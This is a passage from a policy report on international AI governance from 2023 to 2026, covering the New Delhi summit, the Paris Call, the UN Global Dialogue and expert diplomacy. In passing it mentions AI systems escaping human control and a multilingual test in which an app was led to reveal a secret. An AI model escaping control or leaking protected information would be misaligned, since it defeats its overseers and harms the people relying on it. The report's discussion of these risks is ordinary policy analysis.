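That is something of a diplomatic achievement, but it also suggests how little the text requires. Governments at war with each other can sign the same document when neither has to do anything for the other. The list also has large gaps. All 27 EU members endorsed the declaration, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries and five of ASEAN's 11 members did. Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, Nigeria and South Africa are missing. Some of the missing countries may not have answered in time, since there was little to object to.

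#### The American signature

On the same Friday, Michael Kratsios, head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day the United States endorsed the declaration.

Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. A less hopeful reading fits the facts equally well, which is that the United States signed because the text contained none of the global governance it rejects and signing would please India, the host. The American delegation had good reasons to please India. Kratsios was promoting American chips and models as a route to "sovereign" AI, and the two governments issued a separate statement in favour of an approach friendly to entrepreneurs.

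On the sidelines of the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. If either government took on real obligations that week, it more likely did so in these smaller deals than in the declaration.

#### The company pledge

The other main outcome of the New Delhi summit was a pair of commitments by thirteen AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI. The companies agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated information on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to strengthen their testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings, particularly in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

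The second commitment is the best example so far of a summit taking up a concern from outside the usual group of negotiators. The tests in Singapore had already shown why that concern matters. A summit in London or Paris could have produced the same pledge, but none did.

As a promise, however, it is weak. A company could "strengthen" its testing by adding a few hundred questions in Hindi, and neither Nolan nor Singh and colleagues mention a deadline or a duty to publish the results. The Frontier Model Forum's advice on testing in several languages shows that developers are working on the problem, but the Forum might have published it without any pledge. The promise on usage data is more specific, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such studies in 2025, so it required little new work from at least those two companies.

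Reactions in New Delhi were mixed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long called for regulation, told Fortune it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that people in the corridors had discussed concerns from child safety to loss of control, but none of this appeared in the official outcome.

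### Why the texts moved away from safety

People have offered at least four explanations for what happened between Bletchley Park and New Delhi: more countries joined, the US administration changed, each host had its own aims, and companies wanted weaker commitments.

#### More countries

The New Delhi declaration is weak on access to computing power, which many of the newcomers wanted, as well as on safety. If the newcomers had diluted the text, it should have become weaker on the subjects they cared least about, as it did on safety, but stronger on the ones they cared about most. Governments that might have had to share or pay for AI resources had much more reason than Kenya or Bangladesh to insist that the charter on sharing them be non-binding.

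The number of countries probably did matter in another way. An organiser who wants as many signatures as possible has to write a text that the most reluctant government will sign. In 2026 that government was more likely to be the United States, which had been at every summit, than any newcomer.

#### A new government in Washington

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, which is too late to explain its agenda. Velasco and colleagues, writing before the summit, already described French plans for separate tracks on subjects such as the future of work and culture. The leaked draft that barely mentioned risks is dated ten days after the inauguration. France had evidently chosen a broader summit while Joe Biden was still president, but the United States still did not sign the summit statement.

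The explanation works better for New Delhi. India knew that the United States had refused to sign in Paris and disliked talk of safety, and it produced a text that avoided the word. But a host that cared more about content could have gone ahead without the Americans, as France did. The change of government in Washington limited what everyone would sign, and India chose to seek everyone's signature.

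#### The host's aims

The evidence is strongest for the influence of the host, in Britain as much as in India. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018 that the UK find itself a role by convening a global summit on AI. When ChatGPT made the subject urgent, the British government held a summit and founded an institute, but did not regulate the development of advanced models at home. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the UK lacks America's influence over the industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight. It could lead a discussion on safety well without any of these. So the Bletchley agenda reflected the host's position, and wasn't a neutral baseline for judging later summits.

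India had other things to gain. It opened its summit to hundreds of thousands of people, many of them young engineers, whereas the Bletchley Park summit had been closed to the public. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Some policymakers told Fortune that the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering, though India may not have seen this as a failing.

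The host's aims explain the change of subject better than they explain the weak wording. India wanted wider access to AI and could have asked for a firm promise of a specific sum of money or quantity of chips, but the text would then have had far fewer signatories.

#### Industry

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, called the declaration "AI-industry approved". She argued that the American endorsement showed this, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The text does refer favourably to "industry-led voluntary measures", and many executives attended the summit.

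But a text can suit companies without their having asked for it. At Seoul, many of the same companies had accepted a more specific promise than any government did, with a date attached. If they had been the main obstacle to stronger language, their own pledges would probably have been the vaguest of all. A more plausible version of Kak's argument is that companies like specific promises as long as they write them themselves and no government can enforce them. That would explain why the pledges were relatively good but had no rules behind them.

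### A small group that set no deadlines

A meeting on 9 November 2026 is a rough test of whether smaller groups make firmer agreements. President Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. Some of the participants signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the summit series and from the 2025 Paris statement.

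The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six governments to sign: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined them by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Companies that signed include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

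This group wrote a more substantial text than the 90 countries in New Delhi did. The signatories name the loss of human control over AI as a risk. Developers commit to building mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offering whistle-blowers a safe and confidential way to report dangers. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

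They set no date for doing these things and no common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA told The Next Web that the Call lacked teeth. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", a phrase much like the one that weakened the Bletchley declaration. The signatories say only that they see value in exploring whether a joint system for reporting incidents would help. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's copy, includes the word "verification" among the urgent priorities, as does the Dutch government's copy, but the Canadian copy does not. Someone apparently added the word at the last moment, without adding any way for the signatories to verify each other's promises.

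The next table compares the Call with the most specific promises from the four summits.

| Promise | Actor | Specific act | Deadline | Check | Done | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report (Bletchley Park) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Company safety frameworks (Seoul) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4 |
| Ministers' proposals on thresholds (Seoul) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
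| Company data on AI use (New Delhi) | Yes | Yes | None reported | Yes | Unclear | 3 |
| Company tests in more languages (New Delhi) | Yes | No | None reported | No | Unclear | 1 |
| Publishing evaluation findings (Paris Call) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Too early | 3 |

The promises with deadlines were made in 2023 and 2024, and each was due at the next summit. The Paris Call has no next meeting at which anyone must report. The number of governments involved doesn't explain this difference. About thirty took part in the scientific report, which was one of the early promises, while nine signed the Paris Call.

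One comparison is weak evidence. The Call came nine months after New Delhi, when worry about advanced AI had grown, and its signatories were governments and firms that already wanted to sign something about safety. Those conditions favored a strong text, which makes the lack of deadlines more significant. The smaller group was able to be more specific about the dangers, but its commitments were not much more binding.

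### Two tracks, and who would be left watching

In a 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues proposed two tracks for the summits, to keep them open to many countries without asking all of them to agree on everything. The first track would deal only with the most advanced AI. Countries would qualify by criteria such as their technical capabilities, the presence of leading developers on their territory, their pool of experts or their regulations. Leading companies would join them, perhaps as observers. The second track would be open to many more countries and would deal with AI in the public interest.

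They also wanted each summit to build on the last. A small permanent team would keep records and help each new host, the previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together, and officials would meet between summits to track earlier promises. This could have helped with the thresholds. If a French official had been on the planning group in Seoul, and a Korean one in Paris, somebody would at least have had to explain why the proposals were missing.

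The obvious objection to the plan is that it gives most states little say. A country in the second track would attend at the invitation of the host or a steering committee of first-track members. It couldn't bid to host a summit or vote on who did, and it would have no say over the agenda for advanced AI. Yet the harm from an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escaped control wouldn't be confined to the countries that built the models. For some purposes, the criteria also select for the wrong kind of knowledge. For example, the participant who got an app to reveal a secret by asking one question in Khmer came from a country that would meet none of the criteria.

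Supporters of the plan can answer that most states already have little influence. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but its wording was almost final six days before the summit opened, so delegates could do little to change it there. Velasco and colleagues would also review the criteria periodically, which would let more countries qualify over time. This is a reasonable answer, but excluding states by rule is different from their having little influence in practice. A government that had no part in writing a standard for advanced AI may feel little obligation to apply it when a developer wants to build a data centre on its territory.

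The plan has a second weakness, which has become clearer since 2025. Any list of countries with advanced AI has to include the United States, and the present American administration rejects global governance of AI. A core group of 16 would face the same refusal as a summit of 90. The Paris Call avoided this problem by going ahead without the United States and China, so it doesn't test the proposal either.

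Giving a few first-track seats to regional organisations such as the African Union or ASEAN could reduce the objection about spectators. Their members would have to agree on what to say, which is slow, but they would see drafts while there was still time to change them. As another remedy, Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland could use the 2027 Geneva summit to start talks on a shared scientific institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models for countries that can't afford to do it themselves. A government with its own test results would have something to contribute to the first track, if that track's members let it in.

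## What the UN's Global Dialogue shows about including every state

The UN's Global Dialogue is the closest AI diplomacy has come to including everyone, because the UN, unlike a summit host, can't exclude its own members. Governments agreed to create the forum in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on technology, and Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* dates the formal launch to 25 September 2025. Any member state may attend and ask to speak, and companies, researchers and campaigners can apply to take part. The forum can't bind any of them. The official outcome of the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

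### Who came, and who got to speak

Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Only 102 took part in UNESCO's AI talks in 2021. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The higher figures may include people who registered but didn't come.

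Letting everyone speak was harder. Each government had three minutes, while heads of state and countries speaking for a bloc had five. The microphone then switched off, sometimes mid-sentence. Giving all 163 delegations three minutes each would have taken more than eight hours. Automatic transcripts of the two plenary sittings for governments, in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* and *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, contain 56 statements. The co-chairs then ran out of time and apologised to those still waiting.

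Africans read out 20 of those 56 statements. Only 12 African countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so the Dialogue brought in governments that the AI summits had mostly missed. Others took part through the roughly 1,500 written submissions that the UN received before the session. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

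Governments exchanged views less than the word "dialogue" suggests. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had warned against two days of scripted national statements, and the government plenaries consisted largely of them. Ministers rarely answered each other. Separate thematic sessions left more room for discussion, but participants couldn't negotiate a text there either.

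### Who mentioned human rights

The statements are still a good record of what governments chose to put first. EJIL: Talk! compares some of the written statements and finds no reference to human rights in those of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly grounded AI in international human rights law. The next table adds some of the speeches, as delivered. The Group of Friends, a set of countries led by China and Zambia, promotes cooperation on AI skills and infrastructure.

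| Statement | Human rights mentioned | Main request or offer |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Trustworthy AI, with rules that depend on the risk |
| India | Yes | Closing the gaps that keep the Global South from taking part |
| Indonesia | Yes | Help with capacity before countries have to comply with rules |
| Qatar | Yes | Access to computing power and open models, including in Arabic |
| Group of 77 and China | No | Lasting support for skills and institutions, paid for by voluntary funding |
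| Group of Friends | No | An equal right for every state to develop AI |
| China | No | The UN as the main channel, and open-source models |
| Singapore | No | Sharing practical experience |
| United Kingdom | No | Shared evidence and support for other countries' AI |
| United States | No | Wider use of AI, and voluntary cooperation with industry |

India and Indonesia mentioned human rights in their speeches, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not, so the contrast between Japan and the Group of 77 on one side and the EU and Australia on the other does not amount to an East-West divide. Türkiye belongs to the Council of Europe and is subject to its human rights court. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which has human rights in its title. Japan also belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments whose joint statement roots AI governance in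 human rights. Switzerland spoke for the coalition in Geneva. One short text is not enough to show that Japan cares less about rights than Uruguay does.

Uruguay is the most telling case. Its own statement invokes human rights law, but its ambassador also read out the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which does not. Uruguayan culture was the same in both cases, but more than 130 countries had to accept the second text. Five other members of the group, Botswana, Guatemala, India, Indonesia and Qatar, also brought up human rights when they spoke for themselves. This supports the suspicion that blocs drop ideas that not all their members share before anyone outside the bloc hears them.

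EJIL: Talk! concludes that governments are divided over whether a global approach based on human rights is needed. Silence on the subject is weak evidence of that division, because every member state had accepted a founding resolution that lists human rights among the forum's subjects. Even Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) that participants stressed safeguarding human rights.

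The Group of Friends' request is better evidence of a real disagreement. The group wants developers to comply with the national law of each country where people use their systems, especially on data and information security. Suppose a government orders a company to hand over the chat records of its critics. A company that puts national law first would obey, while one that puts international human rights law first would have grounds to refuse. Both could endorse a sentence in favour of human rights without settling whether a company should hand over the records.

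#### Culture in the speeches

Several speakers raised cultural concerns. Eswatini's prime minister said AI must not narrow the world to "a single understanding of progress, identity, or values". Guatemala's delegate asked developers to include indigenous languages and respect ancestral knowledge. Pakistan's minister wanted children to grow up online in an environment rooted in their own cultural values. Saudi Arabia's minister quoted a verse of the Quran about people depending on one another to argue against leaving most computing power in two countries. The minister then described the very large data centres that Saudi Arabia is building, so the cultural argument matched the country's business plans, as India's mottoes had matched its interests in New Delhi.

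Some countries outside the Global Majority shared these concerns. Luxembourg's prime minister warned against AI that makes the world uniform, and Portugal's minister presented a language model built for Portuguese culture. Very little of this reached the co-chairs' summary. Its main conclusions list "cultural" and "linguistic" among AI's implications but include nothing about what anyone should do in response.

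### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the same resolution created, is meant to let governments start from the same evidence. Secretary-General António Guterres had to hold an open call and nominate 40 members, balanced by region and gender, with no more than two from any one country or institution. More than 2,600 people applied. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed his nominees to three-year terms by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve as individuals, and their co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

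The Panel wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks and presented it on the first morning in Geneva. Nine members spoke, each from a different country, including six from Africa, Asia or Latin America. But nationality is only a rough guide to what someone knows. Mennatallah El-Assady, from Egypt, works at a university in Switzerland, and Rita Orji, from Nigeria, works at one in Canada. They may know their home countries well, but a researcher in Cairo or Lagos would see more of how people there use AI now.

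The Panel's broad membership seems to show in its findings, as recorded in the United Nations transcript. Ressa described machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". The Panel found that today's AI serves only a handful of the world's 7,000 languages, but at least 1,000 more already have the foundations developers would need to support them. It also cited research estimating that people had used AI to make sexualised fake images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South. Its economists pointed out that most studies of AI and jobs cover large firms and formal employment in rich countries, so they provide little evidence about economies where much of the work is informal.

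That last finding also shows the limits of regional balance. A Nigerian expert can point out that nobody has studied informal traders in Lagos, but can't supply the missing findings. Orji made the same point about research on AI and persuasion, where the people most exposed to the harm are the least studied. Fixing this would take money for research in those countries, which extra seats on the Panel wouldn't provide.

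It's also hard to say how much of the report's breadth came from its members. The General Assembly had asked for an assessment of AI's opportunities and effects as well as its risks, so even an all-European panel would have had to cover health, farming and work. A narrower panel might have missed the Tigrinya example, though any member could have found it in published research.

Serving as an individual does not remove every national loyalty either. Song Haitao, the Chinese member who presented the findings on governance, credited China with helping developing countries through its work with the UN, and praised open-source AI in much the same terms as China's minister did later that day. He said this in a speech, however, while the report itself needed the other members' agreement. Ressa called their findings the minimum that all 40 could accept, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".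 So scientists can also settle on a lowest common position, though this one still included the finding that no known technique can guarantee that AI will follow instructions or laws.

### Where the positions met

The co-chairs published their summary on 8 September. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, they saw governments and others converging on four points:

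1. AI has great promise for development if people weigh its benefits against its risks, and if countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs sustained investment.
3. Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
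4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

Probably no government would object to any of these. Campaign groups wanted the summary to include prohibitions, for instance on social scoring and biometric mass surveillance, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four points contain no prohibitions and don't mention tests for the most advanced models. According to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", meaning what to govern, what to do first and which body should do it.

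The summary's first point distinguishes between access and capacity, an idea that many developing countries had pressed for and that goes further than the New Delhi declaration's emphasis on access. In Geneva, the Group of 77 argued that the next divide would be over the ability to shape and govern the technology, and Costa Rica's minister said that "access alone is not inclusion". Their arguments probably had some influence on the summary. But the Panel also made the distinction, and so did El Salvador's co-chair in her opening speech, before any government had spoken.

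#### Access and money

EJIL: Talk! identifies access to AI as the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips and computing infrastructure are mainly in the United States and China. Libya's leader said Africa has less than 2 percent of the world's data centres, and Costa Rica's minister said Latin America and the Caribbean attract 1 percent of global investment in AI.

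Guterres told the session that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and computing power. Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported the idea, but no government promised money in the plenary speeches. The Group of 77 asked only for "voluntary" funding. Developing countries had made this concession, the main one, before the talks began, when member states agreed on the word in the Global Digital Compact.

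A network of training and research centres has got further. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for it by July, and Senegal's minister listed China, Germany, India, Japan and Kenya among them. These nominations are specific acts by named governments that outsiders can check. But the network began before the Dialogue, and nominating an existing institute requires very little of a government.

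More training may not help unless UN agencies coordinate better. A review UNESCO presented in Geneva counted 623 UN projects on AI skills and capacity, run by 66 UN bodies. Only 87 of the projects involved more than one body.

#### Children

Protecting children had the widest appeal. Guterres proposed a pledge with three rules for any AI system that a child can access. Companies would have to test the system for child safety, with independent oversight. They would have to stop it from producing sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove any such images. If a child showed signs of distress, the system would have to stop and connect the child to a person who could help.

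The proposal is more precise than anything governments signed in New Delhi because it names the companies, the acts and a form of outside checking. It has no deadline and is still only a proposal. The summary's wording, that everyone must consider the protection of children, is much weaker.

A smaller group had already gone further. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes commitments made under France's G7 presidency that summer, such as having chatbots adjust their language to a child's age and acting jointly against AI-generated abuse images. France had involved Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in the discussions, and its minister said in Geneva that Brazil, Morocco and others supported the initiative on children. On child safety, at least, a few countries wrote the commitments and then looked for wider support, and the Dialogue was a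 good place to find it.

Some governments had also acted alone. Indonesia's minister said platforms had closed 5 million accounts in five months under a 2025 regulation that keeps under-16s off high-risk services. The other delegations could learn from that, though Indonesia hadn't needed an international agreement to act.

### What leaders said in New York

In September the argument moved to the General Assembly's annual meeting of national leaders. By then prominent researchers and executives were publicly disagreeing about whether to slow development of the most advanced AI. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected the positions of eleven governments in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, and these governments did not share a single Global Majority view.

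President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every state should have the chance to shape the rules. Bangladesh's prime minister asked for affordable technology and training. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop AI in line with its own goals. Nigeria's vice-president, reading the president's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." President Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate AI in advance. Nigeria and Argentina are closer to the Trump administration on this than to Türkiye or Barbados.

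Some smaller countries want stronger rules than the largest AI powers do, so they are unlikely to be the ones who weaken an agreement. In Geneva, Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles are not enough and asked for rules that people can audit. Bahrain's minister said the country was leading early work on a possible AI treaty.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told a Security Council briefing on 23 September that Pakistan takes calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The worry is reasonable, because if governments froze development, the leading companies would stay ahead and everyone else would depend on them for access. An agreement could address this by letting other countries use the existing models, or by giving their experts a role in deciding when the freeze should end.

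The position also fits Pakistan's history. Pakistan has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it calls discriminatory because the treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. So the argument probably comes more from Pakistan's experience of unequal access to technology than from its culture. Even so, the leading AI countries have little reason to make the argument themselves.

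Two African governments hinted that they could trade minerals. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt, most of which comes from Congolese mines. South Africa's foreign minister made a similar connection. An offer of minerals for computing power would be much harder to ignore than an appeal to fairness, though it would more likely lead to bilateral deals than to a global one.

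Meanwhile, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for independent evaluation, common standards and testing of frontier models before companies release them. Norway's government said that 22 leaders supported it at launch. The appeal is more specific than the co-chairs' four points, but the number of countries behind it is about a ninth of the UN's membership.

### Legitimacy first, or the least anyone will accept

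Supporters of the Dialogue argue that states have to trust the process and share some basic knowledge before they make commitments, and don't usually claim that it has produced any yet. Guy Ryder, a senior UN official, told the closing panel that the UN's advantage is the legitimacy it gets from including every country. Ressa gave the more practical reason that most countries can't yet test or audit AI systems, or govern them on their own terms. Officials who can't tell whether a safety rule makes sense have little reason to accept it, and may suspect that it protects foreign companies.

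Climate diplomacy is a precedent for this argument. Governments created a scientific panel in 1988, it reported in 1990, and nearly every state joined a climate convention that opened two years later. The convention set no binding limits on emissions, but the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set them for rich countries. Without the shared science and the universal convention, governments might never have agreed to Kyoto. But global carbon dioxide emissions have grown by more than half since 1990. Bengio told the Dialogue that some measures of AI progress double every few months, so a comparable delay could do much more harm.

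The opposing case is that a forum open to everyone will settle on whatever its most reluctant member can accept. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) treats this as the Dialogue's central difficulty, because the universal membership that gives it legitimacy also makes it hard to agree on anything substantial. Iceland's president warned in Geneva that principles without practice can give false comfort. Finlay's *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) argues that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists, which suggests that the problem isn't a lack of discussion about principles.

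Governments didn't negotiate the summary, so the first session didn't really test this theory, although the four points of convergence seem to support it. The co-chairs may have chosen cautious wording to keep every government willing to come back. Less cautious co-chairs could have written a bolder summary, but it would have had no more force.

The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, should be a better test, because its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, need governments to agree on the "common understandings". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact that September. If governments insist on consensus, the United States can block any sentence that goes beyond voluntary cooperation, which its delegate in Geneva called the only approach agile enough for AI security. The General Assembly can also vote, as it did on the Scientific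 Panel, and a majority could adopt a stronger text without the support of the United States, whose companies build many of the leading models.

On 23 November 2026 Guterres went much further and asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). By comparison, UNESCO's members needed two years to produce a voluntary recommendation, and the General Assembly spent about eight months on the terms of the Dialogue and the Panel alone. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the next Secretary-General will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

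A narrower agreement might be possible by then. The Group of Friends asked countries to share safety test data and tools for assessing risk. Cambodia's minister wanted regulators to exchange information about new AI capabilities and cooperate on monitoring incidents, and the Brookings account of the G7's discussions also includes incident sharing. Each government could agree to name an office to receive reports of serious AI incidents and to publish its contact details by a fixed date. This would cost very little, give Cambodia some of the knowledge it asked for, and be compatible with Washington's preference for voluntary cooperation with companies.

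## What unofficial talks between experts have led to

Two governments that want to warn each other about AI incidents first have to agree on what counts as an incident. An official who suggests a definition may seem to commit a ministry to it, whereas a scientist at a private meeting can suggest several and quickly drop most of them. This freedom is the main argument for Track 2 talks, which are between private experts, and for Track 1.5 talks, where officials join them.

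### How an idea is supposed to reach officials

Supporters expect the talks to work in stages. First, participants meet often enough to learn whom they can trust, and they agree on what their terms mean. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both safety and security, so an American and a Chinese expert can sign the same translated sentence and mean different things. Such misreadings may partly explain why mixed pairs did worse in the bargaining experiments. Participants then try out proposals that nobody has to defend afterwards. Finally, they pass the best ones to officials by briefing a minister, taking a government job or publishing a text that diplomats can copy.

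Experts who are close to their governments find it easier to pass ideas to officials but speak less freely. Herman Kraft called this the "autonomy dilemma" in a 2000 article on Track 2 diplomacy in Southeast Asia, where many of the think tanks involved had close ties to governments. Organisers of AI talks often choose to stay close to governments. For instance, AI Safety Connect gathers policymakers, companies and academics twice a year alongside the AI summits and the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

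If a handover took place, it should leave some of this evidence:

| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same people | A participant later advises the negotiators | The same few experts may attend every meeting |
| The same wording | An unusual phrase appears in both texts | Both texts may have copied an older one |
| The right order in time | The experts' text came first | Officials may already have been drafting |
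| Testimony | A negotiator credits the meeting | Participants like to think they mattered |

All four together would be strong evidence. The order of events alone is weak evidence, because experts have already proposed almost everything a government might do about AI.

### What historians credit to Pugwash

The best-documented precedent is the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings about nuclear weapons. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The 22 participants included three from the Soviet Union, three from Japan and one from China, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan. The conferences and one of their founders, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

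In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed a way to monitor a ban on underground nuclear tests. Each country would allow sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on its territory, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations. The idea probably came from the conference, given the timing and how specific the device was. But the two governments still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

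Historians also credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles. At a conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences would speed up the arms race, since each side would build more missiles to get through them. Soviet scientists disagreed at first. Premier Alexei Kosygin still argued for missile defences when he met President Johnson in 1967, but Moscow signed the treaty five years later. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that years of contact between scientists helped change Soviet minds. He also thinks the Soviet system made this easier in one respect, because advisers had to persuade only a few leaders and not a legislature. Moscow also had other reasons to give up the defences, which were expensive and unreliable.

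Later historians have paid more attention to the scientists' governments. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), edited by Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse, describes how states on both sides watched the meetings and tried to use them. Chinese scientists stopped attending in the early 1960s, after Beijing fell out with Moscow, and returned only in the 1980s. Governments can therefore close private channels between scientists, perhaps just when those channels would be most useful.

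### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the first edition of the Singapore Consensus, the experts' list of priorities for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how a committee of eight wrote a draft, sent it to all the participants and revised it several times. Two of the eight worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing and three at American universities. None of the five people who coordinated the writing worked in China, though two were Singaporean officials. The committee drew on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and British and American government bodies.

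Chinese researchers helped to plan the first edition of the Singapore Consensus, in 2025, and commented on it, but much of the starting material came from Western work. They had a bigger part in the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). People from Chinese institutions held five of the 14 seats on its steering committee, and one of the three lead writers came from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined the contributors, who had included no large Chinese developer in 2025. Two contributors came from a research institute under China's industry ministry. Neither edition lists anyone from a US federal agency.

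#### What the text leaves out

Both editions cover technical research and exclude policy research. Scientists who sign can agree that the world needs better ways to measure when a model is too dangerous, without agreeing on who would set the limit or what should happen to a company that crosses it. The text also has no substantive discussion of the subjects that most divide Washington and Beijing, such as export controls on chips. Song and colleagues concentrate on "areas of mutual interest", and compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about air safety. They don't say that they left out policy to get agreement, but it is hard to see how they would have got it otherwise.

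The second edition comes closer to policy. It sorts the research by problems that governments recognise, such as child safety. It calls for work on clear red lines for AI that undermines human control, and on hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove they were keeping a promise without revealing secrets. Bengio and colleagues admit that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. That is a fair criticism of their own project, since incentives are mostly a matter of policy.

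#### Who has used it

There is little public evidence that governments or funders have acted on the Consensus. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singapore's officials recommended the first edition as a research roadmap and a common language for countries such as ASEAN members. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still wrote only that they hoped the Consensus would inform research funding, and their summary names no funder or ministry that had changed its plans. Singapore's government is the most likely user, but its officials helped write the text, so its use would hardly be a case of outside experts passing their work to a government.

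Yi Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed to the first edition of the Consensus in April 2025 and seven months later led a report for the World Internet Conference in China. That report mostly covers what the Consensus left out, including the UN's role and the harm done by technology controls, so the overlap in people doesn't show that the Consensus's ideas carried over into it.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

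The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have been more willing to tell governments what to do. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang called the first meeting in October 2023. Each of the four meetings so far has ended with a statement.

| Meeting | Main requests | Closest official step |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and a global network of institutes studies it | Network of government safety institutes, 2024 |
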